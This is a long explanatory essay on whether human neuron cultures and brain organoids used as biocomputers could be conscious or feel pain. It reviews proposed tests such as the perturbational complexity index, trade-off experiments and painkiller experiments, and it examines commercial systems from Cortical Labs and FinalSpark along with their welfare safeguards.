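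Bayne and colleagues distinguish two roles that the deeper brain structures might play in consciousness. These structures might trigger it in the cortex, in which case something else, such as electrical stimulation, could trigger it too. Or their activity might be part of what consciousness consists of, in which case stimulating the cortex alone would never be enough. Nobody knows which is right. If the deeper structures are only a trigger, a biocomputing chip that stimulates a culture all day might act as a crude substitute for them, even if its signals are only meant to convey the position of a ball.

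### Is confident dismissal premature?

Wood and colleagues object to scientists who call concern about organoid consciousness "biologically unfounded" or claim that such consciousness could never arise. They are right on this narrow point. Nobody understands consciousness well enough to say that it could never arise in organoids, and laboratories are trying to overcome several of the obstacles that sceptics list, such as small size and missing cell types.

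Wood and colleagues' main argument starts from heart organoids, which begin to beat once they are mature enough. Brain organoids, they argue, are human brain cells carrying out the same genetic program that produces a conscious brain in a fetus, and scientists only support the process by supplying nutrients and removing barriers. They think the burden of proof is therefore on sceptics to explain why consciousness should be the one function that fails to appear.

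But brain development depends on more than brain cells. In a fetus, the brain develops along with organs, muscles and senses that send it signals. Croxford and Bayne note that an unguided organoid grows into a jumble rather than a brain, with some regions duplicated and others missing. Porsdam Mann and colleagues likewise write that organoids don't have an embryo's potential to develop into a conscious person "to anywhere near the same degree".

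The heart comparison helps the sceptics. Heart cells beat by themselves, so it isn't surprising that a clump of them beats. But a heart organoid doesn't circulate blood, because that requires vessels and a body. The brain's equivalent of beating is firing, which brain organoids do. Consciousness might be more like circulation, in that it needs more than the tissue itself. Sceptics aren't treating consciousness as a special case, since they don't expect an organoid to see, speak or remember past events either.

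The shift in the burden of proof only works against people who claim certainty, such as those who say that organoids will never be conscious. It doesn't work against someone who says that there is no good reason yet to think they will be, or we would need the same proof for every system that no one has shown to be unconscious. Croxford and Bayne propose a more useful standard, reasonable suspicion based on assumptions that most experts accept. Newborns and many animals meet it, but Croxford and Bayne think that organoids without bodies don't. They apply the same standard to claims based on integrated information theory, since anyone who protected organoids on that basis would also have to protect thermostats.

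The two papers also disagree less than their titles suggest. Croxford and Bayne exclude assembloids with senses or muscles and organoids connected to computers from their argument, while Wood and colleagues exclude organoids that model a single brain region. They therefore disagree mainly about unguided organoids and simple assembloids in isolation, where the sceptics, Croxford and Bayne, have the better case today. Wood and colleagues concede that even a mature network might be an "empty house", with the right activity but no experience. The argument from natural development barely applies to the flat cultures used in biocomputing, because they never begin to develop into a brain.

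### Does a simulated world count as a body?

The best argument against organoid consciousness does not cover closed-loop cultures. Croxford and Bayne exclude organoids joined to a robot or a computer from their conclusions, and say there may be a strong case for precaution with such systems. Developers of these systems advertise embodiment, which sceptics say organoids lack. Patel and colleagues, two of whom work at Cortical Labs, write of "new forms of embodied intelligence". It remains a question whether playing Pong gives a culture a body.

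It shouldn't matter much that the world is simulated, because nothing in the pulses a neuron receives shows whether they began in an eye or in a computer. If a body matters because input shapes the brain's wiring, a simulated body could shape it too. The loop also partly meets the requirement for representation. DishBrain's firing in response to the ball moved the paddle, which is closer to using a representation than anything in an isolated organoid. In Brainoware, by contrast, only the software used the organoid's activity.

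But DishBrain was connected to its world only through eight input electrodes and one paddle, for twenty minutes at a time. Croxford and Bayne's premise requires a *history* of sensing and acting, and DishBrain's cultures grew for weeks without one before their first game. The difference is one of degree, so a commercial system that ran a richer simulation for months, starting while the neurons were still forming their connections, would have a much better claim to meet the premise. It would have no better claim to consciousness under integrated information theory unless the input had changed how the cells were connected, and it would still lack the specialized systems that a workspace needs.

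Current closed-loop experiments give the neurons no body to regulate. A DishBrain culture that missed every ball got the same nutrients and warmth as one that played well. The random pulses disturbed the culture, but its survival didn't depend on avoiding them. On theories that connect feeling with staying alive, this gap is more serious than the lack of arms and legs, and a more detailed game wouldn't fill it. A system that supplied nutrients only when the neurons performed well might begin to fill it. None of the training experiments did this, and on these theories it would be the design most likely to cause bad feelings in the tissue.

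## Tests proposed for detecting sentience in a dish

To check whether a patient is conscious, a doctor asks questions and gives simple instructions. If the patient doesn't respond, the doctor looks for signs such as blinking or pulling away from something painful. Organoids can't blink or recoil, so they would fail such a test, as Scientific American's *Can Lab-Grown Brains Become Conscious?* points out. Failing would therefore not show that an organoid feels nothing.

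Researchers can connect the tissue to something it can move. Lavazza (2021), in *‘Consciousnessoids’*, mentions organoids that sent impulses to a spinal cord and made a muscle contract. The movement is hard to interpret, though, because the tissue has no natural behaviour to compare it with. We take a dog's limp as a sign of pain partly because it protects the injured leg. The effect of a culture's firing, however, depends on an engineer's choices. If Kagan's team had swapped the "up" and "down" patches in the software, the same spikes would have sent the DishBrain paddle the other way.

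The worst difficulty is calibrating the tests. Researchers can check a new test for unresponsive patients on people who can say whether they were conscious. No neuron culture is known to be conscious, so researchers can't check whether a test for cultures would detect one that was. They also disagree about whether the closest comparisons, such as a fetal brain or a surgically isolated piece of cortex, are conscious. Niikawa, Hayashi and colleagues wrote in 2022 that there was no widely accepted procedure for deciding whether organoids are conscious, and that is still true.

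Neuroscience News' *Can Neuroscience Measure True AI Consciousness?* summarizes a 2026 critique according to which popular experiments on consciousness fail to distinguish awareness from information processing that occurs without it. If the critique is even partly right, any measure borrowed from those experiments to test cultured tissue would have the same flaw.

### The perturbational complexity index

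*Organoids*, a systematic review of the ethical literature, cites nine works that mention the perturbational complexity index (PCI) as a possible way to screen organoids for consciousness. Adenauer Casali and colleagues introduced the index in 2013 for use on people.

A magnetic coil held against the head delivers a brief pulse, which makes a patch of cortex fire. Electrodes on the scalp record the response over the next fraction of a second. The researchers repeat the pulse many times and average the recordings, so activity unrelated to the pulse mostly cancels out. From the scalp signals, they estimate which parts of the cortex responded and when. They write a 1 for each place and moment where activity clearly rose above its level before the pulse, and a 0 everywhere else. Then they measure how well a computer can compress the resulting grid.

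In dreamless sleep, the response either stays near the pulse or spreads as a simple wave that is much the same everywhere. The grid compresses well in either case. In a waking brain, the response spreads but differs from place to place, so the grid compresses badly. A high score therefore requires activity that both spreads and varies across the brain. *A Compression-Complexity Measure of Integrated Information* (2016) calls these properties integration and differentiation.

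In a toy version with four places and four moments, each block of four digits shows what the four places did at one moment.

| Response | Grid | Pieces after compression | Number of pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four places switch on and off together | 1111 0000 1111 0000 | 1, 1110, 0001, 1110000 | 4 |
| The places respond differently | 1011 0001 1101 0010 | 1, 0, 11, 00, 0111, 010, 010 | 7 |

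The compression method, Lempel–Ziv, reads the digits from left to right and cuts them into pieces. Each piece is the longest stretch that can be copied from earlier digits, plus one new digit. A copy can include digits it has just produced, so a single 1 is enough to produce 111. In the first grid, the last seven digits repeat an earlier stretch, so one piece covers them. The second grid has the same number of ones but less repetition, so it needs seven pieces.

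To compare grids of different sizes, researchers use this formula:

PCI = c × log₂L / (L × H)

Here c is the number of pieces and L is the number of digits. H is the source entropy, which is 1 when half the digits are ones and falls towards 0 as either digit becomes rare. Dividing by H keeps the score from changing just because more or less of the cortex was active. Both toy grids have L = 16 and H = 1, so their scores differ only because one has 7 pieces and the other has 4. Grids this short can only serve as illustrations, because the formula assumes a very long string of digits.

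According to *Survey of Consciousness Theory from Computational Perspective* (2023), the index's cutoff reliably separates conscious from unconscious states in people, with waking, dreaming sleep and ketamine anaesthesia on the conscious side. The ketamine result is the most impressive, because those patients seem unconscious from the outside. Silvia Casarotto and colleagues set the cutoff at 0.31, using 150 people who could say, at the time or afterwards, whether they had been conscious.

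### Why the human cutoff does not carry over

Researchers have already computed versions of the index for tissue in a dish. *State-dependent brain responsiveness, from local circuits to the whole brain* (2025) lists work on slices of cortex and flat cell cultures that used electrical pulses instead of magnetic ones and recorded the firing of neurons instead of scalp signals. In the slices, chemicals that help keep a living brain awake made the responses more complex, much as waking up does, though nobody concluded that the slices were awake. In 2021 Ilaria Colombi and colleagues tried one of these chemicals on flat cortical cultures. Spontaneous activity became much more complex, but PCI rose only moderately, and they suspected that an unstructured network lacks the circuits it would need to score higher. Organoids have more structure than a flat layer, so they might score higher.

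Such experiments are useful for studying networks, but the review is right that they can't be used to infer consciousness directly. The human cutoff separates two states of a brain that we already know can be conscious. Data from sleeping and waking people can't show whether some other network can be conscious at all. *Brain organoids and organoid intelligence* similarly calls for comparative validation before anyone applies clinical measures to organoids.

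The score also depends on the number of electrodes, the strength of the pulse and the rule for what counts as a response, so a score of 0.31 from a chip is not equivalent to 0.31 from a scalp. Wang and colleagues report that the electrical activity of organoids depends heavily on how a laboratory grows them and that other laboratories can't easily reproduce it, so laboratories would also struggle to agree on a score.

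A low score wouldn't rule out sentience either. On theories that place feeling in the midbrain, feeling doesn't depend on a complex cortical response, so tissue could feel something while scoring near zero.

Other electrical measures are worse. *Real-time sensing-integrated organoid-on-a-chip platforms* describes synchrony, oscillations and entropy as "quantifiable metrics for proto-conscious states". But a network that fires in unison, as in a seizure, scores high on synchrony and low on PCI. A laboratory that relied on synchrony could therefore see signs of sentience in activity that would suggest a loss of consciousness in a patient.

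### Neuron counts

Counting neurons is much easier. The 2025 Asilomar Conference report describes organoids of one to two million neurons as "comparable to a bee brain", and a honeybee has roughly a million. Zimmer writes that hundreds of scientists signed a declaration in 2024 that there was a realistic possibility that many animals, including honeybees, have conscious experience, though some researchers called the declaration premature. If a bee can feel with a million neurons, an organoid with a similar number might too.

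Zimmer gives two million as the upper limit for neurons and other cells combined in one of Arlotta's organoids, so the number of neurons must be lower. But the comparison wouldn't work even with exact counts. The human cerebellum contains about four-fifths of the brain's neurons, yet people born without one are conscious, so how the cells connect evidently matters more than how many there are.

People came to suspect that bees are sentient by watching their behavior, not by counting their cells. That behavior depends on eyes, antennae, and a brain that evolution has organized around finding food and getting home. An organoid with the same number of cells has hardly any of that organization. A DishBrain chip also held about a million cells, so by 2022 a flat culture had matched the honeybee in number of cells alone.

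The bee comparison does still count against dismissing an organoid merely because it is small.

A limit based on neuron numbers could therefore protect a large, disorganized lump that feels nothing while permitting experiments on a smaller, better connected system that does feel. It would also be easy to get around. Feng Guo's laboratory, which built Brainoware, has made phone-sized devices that hold half a dozen organoids linked by wires, and hopes to scale up to hundreds of neuron clusters. Such a device could exceed the limit if its organoids were counted together but not if they were counted separately.

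### Learning

A rat's spinal cord can learn after surgeons have cut it off from the brain, and a gel can get better at Pong. Learning is therefore doubtful evidence of sentience, although it looks like a better marker because it involves doing something.

People also seem to learn while unconscious. SciTechDaily describes an experiment in which researchers recorded single neurons in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, while anaesthetised patients heard a repeated tone with an occasional different one. The neurons distinguished the odd tones, and their responses grew stronger over time. This change may be a simple form of learning, and it occurred in a mature human brain, the most relevant tissue for comparison, while the patient was presumably unaware of anything. The patients might have had some experience under anaesthesia and later forgotten it, so the experiment doesn't prove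 that they learned without awareness. Still, it is hard to see how a similar change in an organoid could be good evidence of feeling.

Michael Levin, a biologist who builds small living machines from frog and human cells, told IAI TV (*Michael Levin*) that his group has found memory and learning in cells and tissues outside the brain. He thinks science suffers from "mind blindness" and that minds may be far more common than we assume. He may be right, but if learning is evidence of a mind wherever it occurs, it gives us no reason to worry about neurons in particular, and we would also have to ask whether a great deal of ordinary tissue is sentient.

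More demanding kinds of learning might be more informative. The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka have proposed unlimited associative learning as a marker of consciousness in animals. It requires an animal to learn about new combinations of stimuli, connect a signal to a consequence that follows after a gap, and build on what it has already learned. None of the training experiments from DishBrain to *Doom* tested for this. Larger systems may get closer to it. Starr (2026), in *Scientists Connected 3 Human Mini-Brains in a Dish*, reports that three connected organoids learned something that others couldn't.

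Even the demanding version of the test is less reliable for neurons that engineers have trained. In animals, such learning comes with a body, needs and a long evolutionary history. A company that trains neurons to compute is trying to produce only the learning, and it may succeed without producing whatever usually goes with it.

A failure to learn is also weak evidence against sentience. People with profound amnesia can't form new memories of events, yet nobody doubts that they can feel pain.

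### From avoidance to suffering

DishBrain's cultures came to avoid random pulses, and it's tempting to conclude, as we often would with an animal, that the pulses felt bad.

In an animal, avoidance is only one part of the evidence of feeling. The animal may also guard a wound, stop eating, or stay away for days from the place where it got hurt. DishBrain shows only avoidance, and the Hebbian explanation, that random pulses disrupt connections and regular ones stabilize them, accounts for it without any feeling. If an unfeeling culture would learn to avoid the random pulses about as readily as a feeling one, then seeing a culture avoid them should barely change how likely we think it is to feel anything.

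Such pulses might not cause pain even in a complete brain. When surgeons stimulate the cortex of an awake patient, they usually produce twitches, tingling or flashes of light, and only rarely pain.

Some people are too quick to dismiss the question of whether an organoid could feel pain because the brain has no pain receptors of its own. In *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research*, Julian Koplin and Julian Savulescu note that the membranes around the brain do have such receptors and might develop in an organoid. They add that suffering is broader than pain, and that an organoid might suffer from a lack of sensation. The bioethicist Lomax Boyd argues in *Tiny 'brains' grown in the lab could become conscious and feel pain* that an organoid with the right internal circuits would need no outside signal to feel pain, just as people can feel pain in a limb they have lost. Boyd is right that receptors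 aren't necessary, but his argument depends on the organoid having the right circuits, and nobody knows which ones those are or has found them in a dish.

A test based on avoidance would also miss any distress in tissue that cannot act on its surroundings. A culture in an open loop cannot avoid anything, however bad the stimulation feels, and neither can an organoid in an incubator.

### Trade-offs and painkillers

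Experiments on animals suggest what better evidence would look like. Matilda Gibbons and colleagues let bumblebees choose between feeders, some of them uncomfortably hot. The bees avoided the hot feeders when all the sugar water was equally sweet, but used them more when they held sweeter water than the others. A simple reflex would make a bee avoid the heat however sweet the water was. The bees seemed to weigh the heat against the sugar, and it is at least plausible that animals do this by feeling good or bad.

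The experiment is hard to repeat with a culture because a culture has nothing it obviously wants. An experimenter might first look for a stimulus that the culture's activity drifts towards, such as a regular burst, and then pair more of that stimulus with more random pulses. If the culture accepted weak pulses but not strong ones, and accepted stronger ones for a larger reward, its behaviour would at least resemble the bees' and would be better evidence than a Pong score. But the compromise could also arise mechanically if one stimulus stabilizes connections and the other disrupts them, and a few lines of code can make the same kind of trade-off.

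Another test uses painkillers. If an animal stops guarding an injury after a dose of morphine, that is a reason to think the injury hurt. The obvious version for a dish, checking whether a painkiller stops a culture from avoiding the pulses, fails because many drugs make neurons fire less. A culture that hardly responds to the pulses will rarely avoid them, whether or not it feels anything.

An experiment with the anaesthetic propofol shows how easily a drug effect could mislead a test for sentience. Daniel Toker, Ranmal Samarasinghe and their colleagues at UCLA gave the drug to assembloids of excitatory neurons, inhibitory neurons and supporting cells. According to UCLA BSCRC's *Stem cell-derived brain models offer a new window into how anesthesia works*, the tissue produced the slow waves typical of general anaesthesia while individual neurons fell quiet. The team concluded that a small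 cortical circuit can generate these waves without the deeper brain structures that researchers had thought necessary. In patients, the waves accompany the loss of consciousness, but here they appeared in tissue that was probably never conscious.

A more careful test would check whether the drug weakens the culture's tendency to avoid the pulses while leaving the cells' immediate response to them intact. People on morphine sometimes describe a similar effect, saying that the pain is still there but no longer bothers them. The culture should also still be able to learn from feedback that nobody suspects of being unpleasant, since otherwise the drug may just be blocking learning.

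A further test would let the culture's own firing release the drug. Lame chickens eat more of a feed containing a painkiller than healthy chickens do, and a culture that released the drug only while random pulses were arriving would be doing something comparable. That result would deserve serious consideration, though the Hebbian explanation could probably be extended to cover it, since any pattern of firing that is followed by calm tends to persist.

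### What researchers propose to do now

The September 2026 Asilomar report lists several ideas for monitoring the field. Participants suggested comparing organoids with simple animals that show evident signs of sentience, and tracking capabilities such as sustained oscillations, responses to stimuli and signs of internal representations. They also suggested that theorists work out which kinds of neural organization matter morally, and that the field agree on which combinations of size, complexity and function should trigger an ethical review instead of a simple report.

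Using weak evidence of sentience to trigger a review is sensible, because a false alarm takes up some of a committee's time, whereas a false verdict of sentience could stop useful medical research. But some of the proposed signs are so common that they would trigger reviews constantly. Trujillo's organoids had sustained oscillations in 2019, and almost every living culture responds to stimuli. If committees get used to approving such cases, they may well also approve one that warrants real concern.

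The opposite error is also possible, because measures of size and complexity suit organoids. A flat culture that spends months in a rich closed loop might never reach the trigger, even though the best argument against organoid consciousness doesn't apply to it. The report also leaves the thresholds to future academic work, which is understandable, but until somebody sets them, people monitoring organoids can record changes without knowing when to act.

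Lucia Melloni, a neuroscientist at Ruhr University Bochum who took part in the conference, wants to test the tissue more directly. On 11 November 2026, she and Stanislas Dehaene of the Collège de France published an experimental framework for investigating whether organoids could become intelligent or conscious. In *Wie man testen kann, ob Gehirn-Organoide Bewusstsein besitzen*, Weiler (2026) quotes Melloni as saying that she doesn't believe organoids are conscious now, but finds it conceivable that they could become so, given how fast the technology is developing. She therefore wants to work out the tests in advance. Starting early makes sense, because people who agree on a test before they know the result will find it harder to explain the result away.

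The experiments might detect something other than feeling. Weiler's announcement refers variously to consciousness, intelligence and having a mind, and an organoid might show signs of one without the others. Dehaene is a leading developer of global workspace theory. A test based on that theory could miss a simple feeling in tissue that has no workspace, so a failed test would reassure only people who already accept the theory. A pass would still be stronger evidence than anything available today.

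A different suggestion, from Brett Kagan and several co-authors, is to use closed-loop cultures to investigate morally relevant states. An experimenter can change the feedback, the simulated body or the type of cell one at a time and repeat the experiment, which nobody could do with a patient or a baby. The loop also gives the tissue a way to act, which tests of trade-offs require.

The results of these tests depend heavily on who decides what counts as a morally relevant state. The dispute over DishBrain began with a definition of sentience that a bacterium could meet, but a definition that is too strict would be just as misleading. Cortical Labs has an interest in a negative result, so it would help if people outside the company chose the criteria and published them before the experiments began.

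The method could also cause the harm it is meant to detect. To find out whether a culture can suffer, researchers would build systems that are more and more likely to suffer and expose them to stimuli that might feel bad. If they got a positive result, they would have to repeat it many times before anyone believed it. Starting with stimuli that cultures seem to favour would reduce this risk and still test whether anything feels good or bad to them.

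## Neuron cultures sold and rented as computers

Researchers are still designing tests for sentience in neuron cultures, but companies already sell the cultures as computers. Cortical Labs sells the CL1, a shoebox-sized machine that keeps a flat culture alive on an electrode chip, and also rents out time on its own machines. FinalSpark, of Vevey, Switzerland, rents out brain organoids. The customers the two companies have named are mostly university researchers, students and small start-ups.

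### The CL1

Cortical Labs launched the CL1 in March 2025 at about $35,000. A nutrient fluid feeds its neurons. The life support also includes waste filters, pumps, temperature control and a gas mixer, according to Brett Kagan in Live Science's *World's first computer that combines human brain with silicon now available*. This keeps the neurons alive for up to six months, according to Cortical Labs' *Introducing the CL1*.

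Customers write programs in Python, which reach the cells through software called biOS. This software runs a simulated world in a closed loop with the cells. Spichak explains that customers can buy a unit and grow their own cells, use one of the company's units over the internet, or pay Cortical Labs to run the whole experiment. TechRadar's *What a deal! You can now rent human brain cells* gave the price of the internet service, called the Cortical Cloud, as $300 a week in 2025. RoboHorizon's *Cortical Labs Is Now Renting Out Human Brain Cells in the Cloud* (2026) gives it as about $2,170 a month, or roughly $500 a week.

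Reports disagree about how many neurons a unit holds. Discover Magazine's *Brain Cells on a Computer Chip Offer Advanced Medical Treatments* gives 800,000, all made from human skin and blood cells. Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues (2026), Cortical Cloud customers at Dresden University of Technology, give the same number in *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks*. An earlier paper from their group, *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2026), gives about 8 million.

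Cortical Labs' own figure is 200,000 neurons per chip. *Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company and the Honda Research Institute, describes putting 100,000 cortical and 100,000 hippocampal neurons on a chip. Some cultures had no hippocampal cells, so they may have started with only half as many neurons. Hon Weng Chong, the company's chief executive, says in *Living computers* (Michael's Newsletter) that about 200,000 is now typical and that the company used closer to 800,000 in its first paper. The higher figure probably comes from DishBrain. The 200,000 figure is the number of cells put on the chip, some of which will have died by the time a customer logs in.

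### Melbourne and Singapore

According to Data Center Dynamics, Cortical Labs hoped when it launched the CL1 to have four stacks of 30 units online by the end of 2025. The rollout took slightly longer. Bloomberg's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026) reported the unveiling of the Melbourne site in March 2026. At the end of April, *Cortical Labs CL1 commercial milestone after AUD $245k grant* (Tarre, 2026) reported that all 120 units were running and that anyone could sign up for the cloud service.

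The second site is at the National University of Singapore, whose medical school exhibited a rack of 20 CL1s on 6 August 2026. Rickie Patani, a neuroscientist there, supervises the cell culture, and DayOne, a data centre company, designed and supports the infrastructure (NUS Medicine, 2026). DayOne plans to move from this trial to one of its commercial data centres and might eventually install up to 1,000 units, if the technology works and regulators approve. When DayOne announced the partnership, the partners had not yet identified suitable rules for governance and biosafety.

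Low power use is the main selling point. Stan (2026), in *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating*, notes that the Singapore announcement gave no energy figures, but reports the company's estimates of about 25 watts for a unit and 800 to 1,000 watts for a full rack. Tarre gives 600 watts for 20 units. Data Center Dynamics gave 850 to 1,000 watts for a single CL1. That is almost certainly the figure for a rack, since Zhou and colleagues monitored 67 units for two days and found a median of 22.7 watts.

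The CL1 uses very little power for a computer, but about as much as a human brain, which has some 430,000 times as many neurons as the CL1's 200,000. Most of the CL1's electricity presumably goes to pumps, heating and electronics, so the device doesn't match the brain's energy efficiency even though it uses brain cells.

Low power doesn't mean much until we know how much work the machine does. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that no fair energy benchmark exists yet, because nobody knows how to measure how much a culture computes. Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026) found in October that nobody had published a figure for energy per task.

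The Dresden experiment allows a rough estimate of energy use per image. Schottlender's team trained a rented culture to tell handwritten zeros from ones in images shrunk to 16 pixels. A session of 1,000 images took about three hours. At 22.7 watts, that is roughly 245 joules per image, for a job a laptop could finish in well under a second. The team wasn't trying to be fast, and its best session reached 95.6 percent accuracy. With four symbols instead of two, accuracy fell to 50.6 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

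A better argument for neurons is that they may learn from less experience. In Zhou's experiment, 26 cultures steered a simulated animal towards food by smell. The team tried about 1,300 settings over 4,000 hours. With the best settings, cultures scored 18 to 25% higher than a small artificial network that had made the same number of moves. The rules for encoding and decoding stayed fixed during each trial, so the main doubt about the *Doom* demonstration doesn't apply here.

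Picking the best of many noisy results makes learning look stronger than it is. The team selected the artificial network's best results in the same way, but noisier performers benefit more from this selection. The artificial network also caught up when given at least four times as many attempts, which required very little computing.

### FinalSpark and other sellers

FinalSpark was the first to offer remote access when it opened its Neuroplatform to outside researchers in 2023, according to Spichak. Scientific American reports that each unit holds four organoids, each half a millimetre wide and fitted with eight electrodes. Subscribers can share a set of four organoids or have their own, and can stimulate and record them day and night, according to FinalSpark's *Instant Access to Human Neurons*. Tom's Hardware gives the academic price as $500 per month, though nine universities got free access.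 FinalSpark's *Our update on biocomputers* (2025) reports that an organoid has survived on electrodes for seven months, up from three.

The Neuroplatform can also deliver chemicals, including dopamine as a reward. In New Atlas' *Living brain-cell biocomputers are now training on dopamine*, co-founder Fred Jordan explains that the company first locks the dopamine in a molecular cage so that the organoid can't detect it. A flash of ultraviolet light opens the cage, so software can release dopamine whenever the organoid fires in a way the experimenter wants. FinalSpark's *Neuroplatform Poster* (2024) describes a run of 240 such steps. This demonstrates that the loop works, but not that an organoid learned from it.

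Dopamine, which Scientific American calls a "feel-good" chemical, doesn't automatically produce pleasure when it reaches neurons. In isolated tissue it can change how readily cells fire and which connections strengthen, and either effect could reinforce a pattern of firing without any pleasure. Still, giving neurons dopamine copies an animal's reward system more directly than DishBrain's regular pulses did. If organoids ever acquire the circuits that dopamine acts on in a brain, FinalSpark's method would be a more plausible way than those pulses to make one feel good, and withholding the dopamine might matter too.

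Other companies are at an earlier stage or have said less about what they sell. Zimmer reports that Biological Black Box, in Baltimore, claims to be building "a new computing life form". Neurodelphus, in Philadelphia, works on brain injury and on computing with different kinds of culture that interact. *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* describes an older system, NeuroRighter, as the first commercial platform that could put neuron cultures in a closed loop.

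### How many neurons make one network

It's tempting to multiply the neurons in a unit by the number of units and compare the total with an animal's brain.

| Installation | Units | Neurons in total | Neurons in the largest single network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, August 2026 | 20 | 4 million | 200,000 |
| Melbourne | 120 | 24 million | 200,000 |
| Singapore, possible expansion | 1,000 | 200 million | 200,000 |

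By the third column, Melbourne has the neurons of two dozen honeybees. By the fourth, it has 120 networks, each with about a fifth as many neurons as one bee. The fourth column is the relevant one, because neurons affect each other through synapses and no synapse crosses from one dish to another. If N cultures hold n neurons each, the share of all pairs of neurons that sit in the same dish is

(n − 1) / (Nn − 1) ≈ 1/N

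In Melbourne that is less than one percent. The other pairs can't connect, however long the cultures live. When Zhou's team ran the same settings on several cultures at once, it combined their scores, much as a drug trial combines results from different patients, but this didn't join the cultures into one larger culture.

Adding units to a rack therefore increases the number of cultures that might feel something, but it doesn't make any one of them more likely to feel or combine them into a bigger mind. The increase would matter a great deal if a single culture could suffer, because there would be 1,000 of them instead of 20.

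Insoo Hyun fears that large arrays of organoids built for computing might develop features of a brain. "If anything is going to support consciousness, it's going to be something like ..." he told Zimmer. Hyun is working on the question with Feng Guo, whose laboratory has already wired half a dozen organoids together. At Cortical Labs, Chong says that one of the next steps is to pass signals between CL1s over a network, and that the company plans to let customers do this themselves.

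How much a link matters depends on what it carries. The strongest links are in assembloids, where axons grow from one organoid into the next. Each axon carries its own signal, and the synapses it forms can strengthen or weaken with use. The result is one piece of tissue for most purposes, so it makes sense to add up the neurons. In Stanford Law School's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions*, law professor Hank Greely imagines joining 20 carefully chosen organoids this way and says the result could be about the size of a mouse brain.

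Electrodes would link two cultures much more sparsely than nerve fibres link the two halves of a human brain. A CL1 has 60 usable electrodes for about 200,000 neurons, or one for every 3,300. The brain has about 200 million fibres joining its halves, or about one for every 80 neurons in the cortex. Each electrode also picks up signals from whichever cells are near it, so much of one culture's activity would never reach the other.

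Software that only averages the outputs of many cultures, or passes a score from one to the next, leaves them as separate as before. A link would be more worrying if many independent channels carried signals both ways, fast enough to change activity still under way and for long enough that the tissue on each side came to depend on the other. Distance is not much of an obstacle, because a signal takes about 30 milliseconds to travel from Melbourne to Singapore through optical fibre, which is longer than a synapse takes but shorter than a typical network-wide burst.

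Commercial pressure partly favors small cultures. Chong says Cortical Labs has been finding out how small a culture can be and still work, because small cultures are cheaper and easier to reproduce. But the next version of the machine will have more electrodes, which would also allow better links.

### From plating to disposal

Zhou's team grew neurons from human stem cells over 30 or 40 days, froze them in liquid nitrogen, and thawed them when it needed a new chip. It used only batches in which over 90 percent of the cells were alive. Some chips first got a layer of 70,000 astrocytes, cells that support neurons. A week after adding the neurons, the team treated the cultures with a drug for one day to stop any cells that were still dividing. It then let the cultures mature for 60 days, replacing half the fluid three times a week. The neurons were about three months old when a culture did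 its first task.

Schottlender's paper describes in unusual detail how a culture is used. The team ran at least 68 sessions on a single culture, with three hours of rest after each, for a total of about 68,000 images and 200 hours of stimulation. The feedback followed DishBrain's. A right answer brought a brief burst, and a wrong one brought four seconds of slow pulses, which the paper calls "punishment". In the least accurate session, about half the answers were wrong, and the punishments added up to more than half an hour.

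Every method of encoding the images that the team compared, except the best one, did worse with feedback training than without it. In later experiments, the culture's activity became concentrated in one small region of the chip, and accuracy declined.

Cortical Labs advertises a lifespan of up to six months for its neuron cultures but doesn't explain on its product pages what happens at the end. Laboratories normally kill human cell cultures with heat or bleach and throw them away as biological waste. Participants at the 2025 Asilomar Conference asked how we should think about creating and destroying neural tissue just to compute with it. They also thought that some people who had donated cells for research might object to this use, which the donors may never have imagined when they consented.

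### What customers may do

Customers of both companies can choose the strength, rate and timing of the pulses, within limits set by the equipment, and decide what the pulses represent. Chong says early users connected cultures to a language model, letting neural activity influence the model's choice of words, and to a trading system that was "not necessarily profitable". FinalSpark has connected a language model to its platform so that the model can run experiments on organoids by itself. One FinalSpark user describes a "virtual baby simulation project". In an art installation called SOMA, visitors in Zurich press on a soft sheet, and each touch sends an electrical signal to an organoid in Vevey.

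None of this is obviously cruel, and most of it is probably harmless. But neither company's product pages list anything that a customer must not do to the cells, and Cortical Labs' home page links to a privacy policy but not to terms of use or a policy on the welfare of the cultures. Such terms may appear in contracts or at sign-up. FinalSpark also asks people to apply for access, so it can turn them away.

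Spichak reports that both companies work with bioethicists but doesn't detail what this has changed. Kagan has also written about the ethics of the field. This is more than many young companies do, but it doesn't bind customers to any rules.

In *Cortical Cloud*, Cortical Labs promises to monitor "neural health and performance" continuously. One measure it uses internally is the branching ratio, the average number of neurons that each firing neuron sets off. At a ratio of one, activity passes steadily through the network. Below one it fades, and above one it can grow out of control, as in a seizure. Chong says cultures drift away from a ratio of one when left alone and return towards it when they play Pong.

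A branching ratio is a sensible check on whether a culture works, but it can't rule out distress, because a network could in principle pass signals along well while feeling terrible, just as a healthy animal can be in pain. Neither company has described any monitoring for distress, though nobody has a validated test they could use. They could already take precautions that don't require one, such as publishing limits on stimulation, recording what each culture goes through, and requiring a review before customers link units together.

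Chong doesn't believe that the CL1 is conscious. He points out that it has about 200,000 neurons in a nearly flat layer, without the columns and three-dimensional organization of a real cortex. He also says that the monsters in *Doom* reach the neurons only as patterns, and that the neurons would respond in the same way to a cheerful game. He is surely right about the monsters, and his other reasons are fair today, but his company is working to remove them. It is testing tiny wells and channels that give cultures more structure, mixing cell types because mixed cultures learn better, and planning to connect units.

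The marketing is less cautious. *Introducing the CL1* tells customers that they can "connect directly to the brain", although Chong says the CL1 is not a brain. The same page calls the machine an "ethically superior alternative to animal testing", which is true only if the neurons feel nothing, or at least much less than the animals they replace.

### The sceptics and the companies' replies

Sergiu Pașca objects to the publicity about start-ups that promise AI computers with organoids at their core. "The P.R. has gone way ahead of what's been done," he told Zimmer. Participants at Asilomar shared his concern and also blamed university press offices and researchers who want funding. They cited claims of having created sentience as an example of overstatement. Journalists exaggerate too. National Geographic's *Scientists want to build 'living' computers* mentions "living tissue that can feel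 pain" in passing, though nobody has shown that such tissue can feel pain.

Tony Zador, a computational neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, thinks building computers from living neurons is "fundamentally misguided". He argues that neurons evolved to do particular biological jobs, so there is no reason to expect that a collection of them can be turned into a general-purpose computer. Cortical Labs, by contrast, calls the neuron "infinitely flexible" on its product page.

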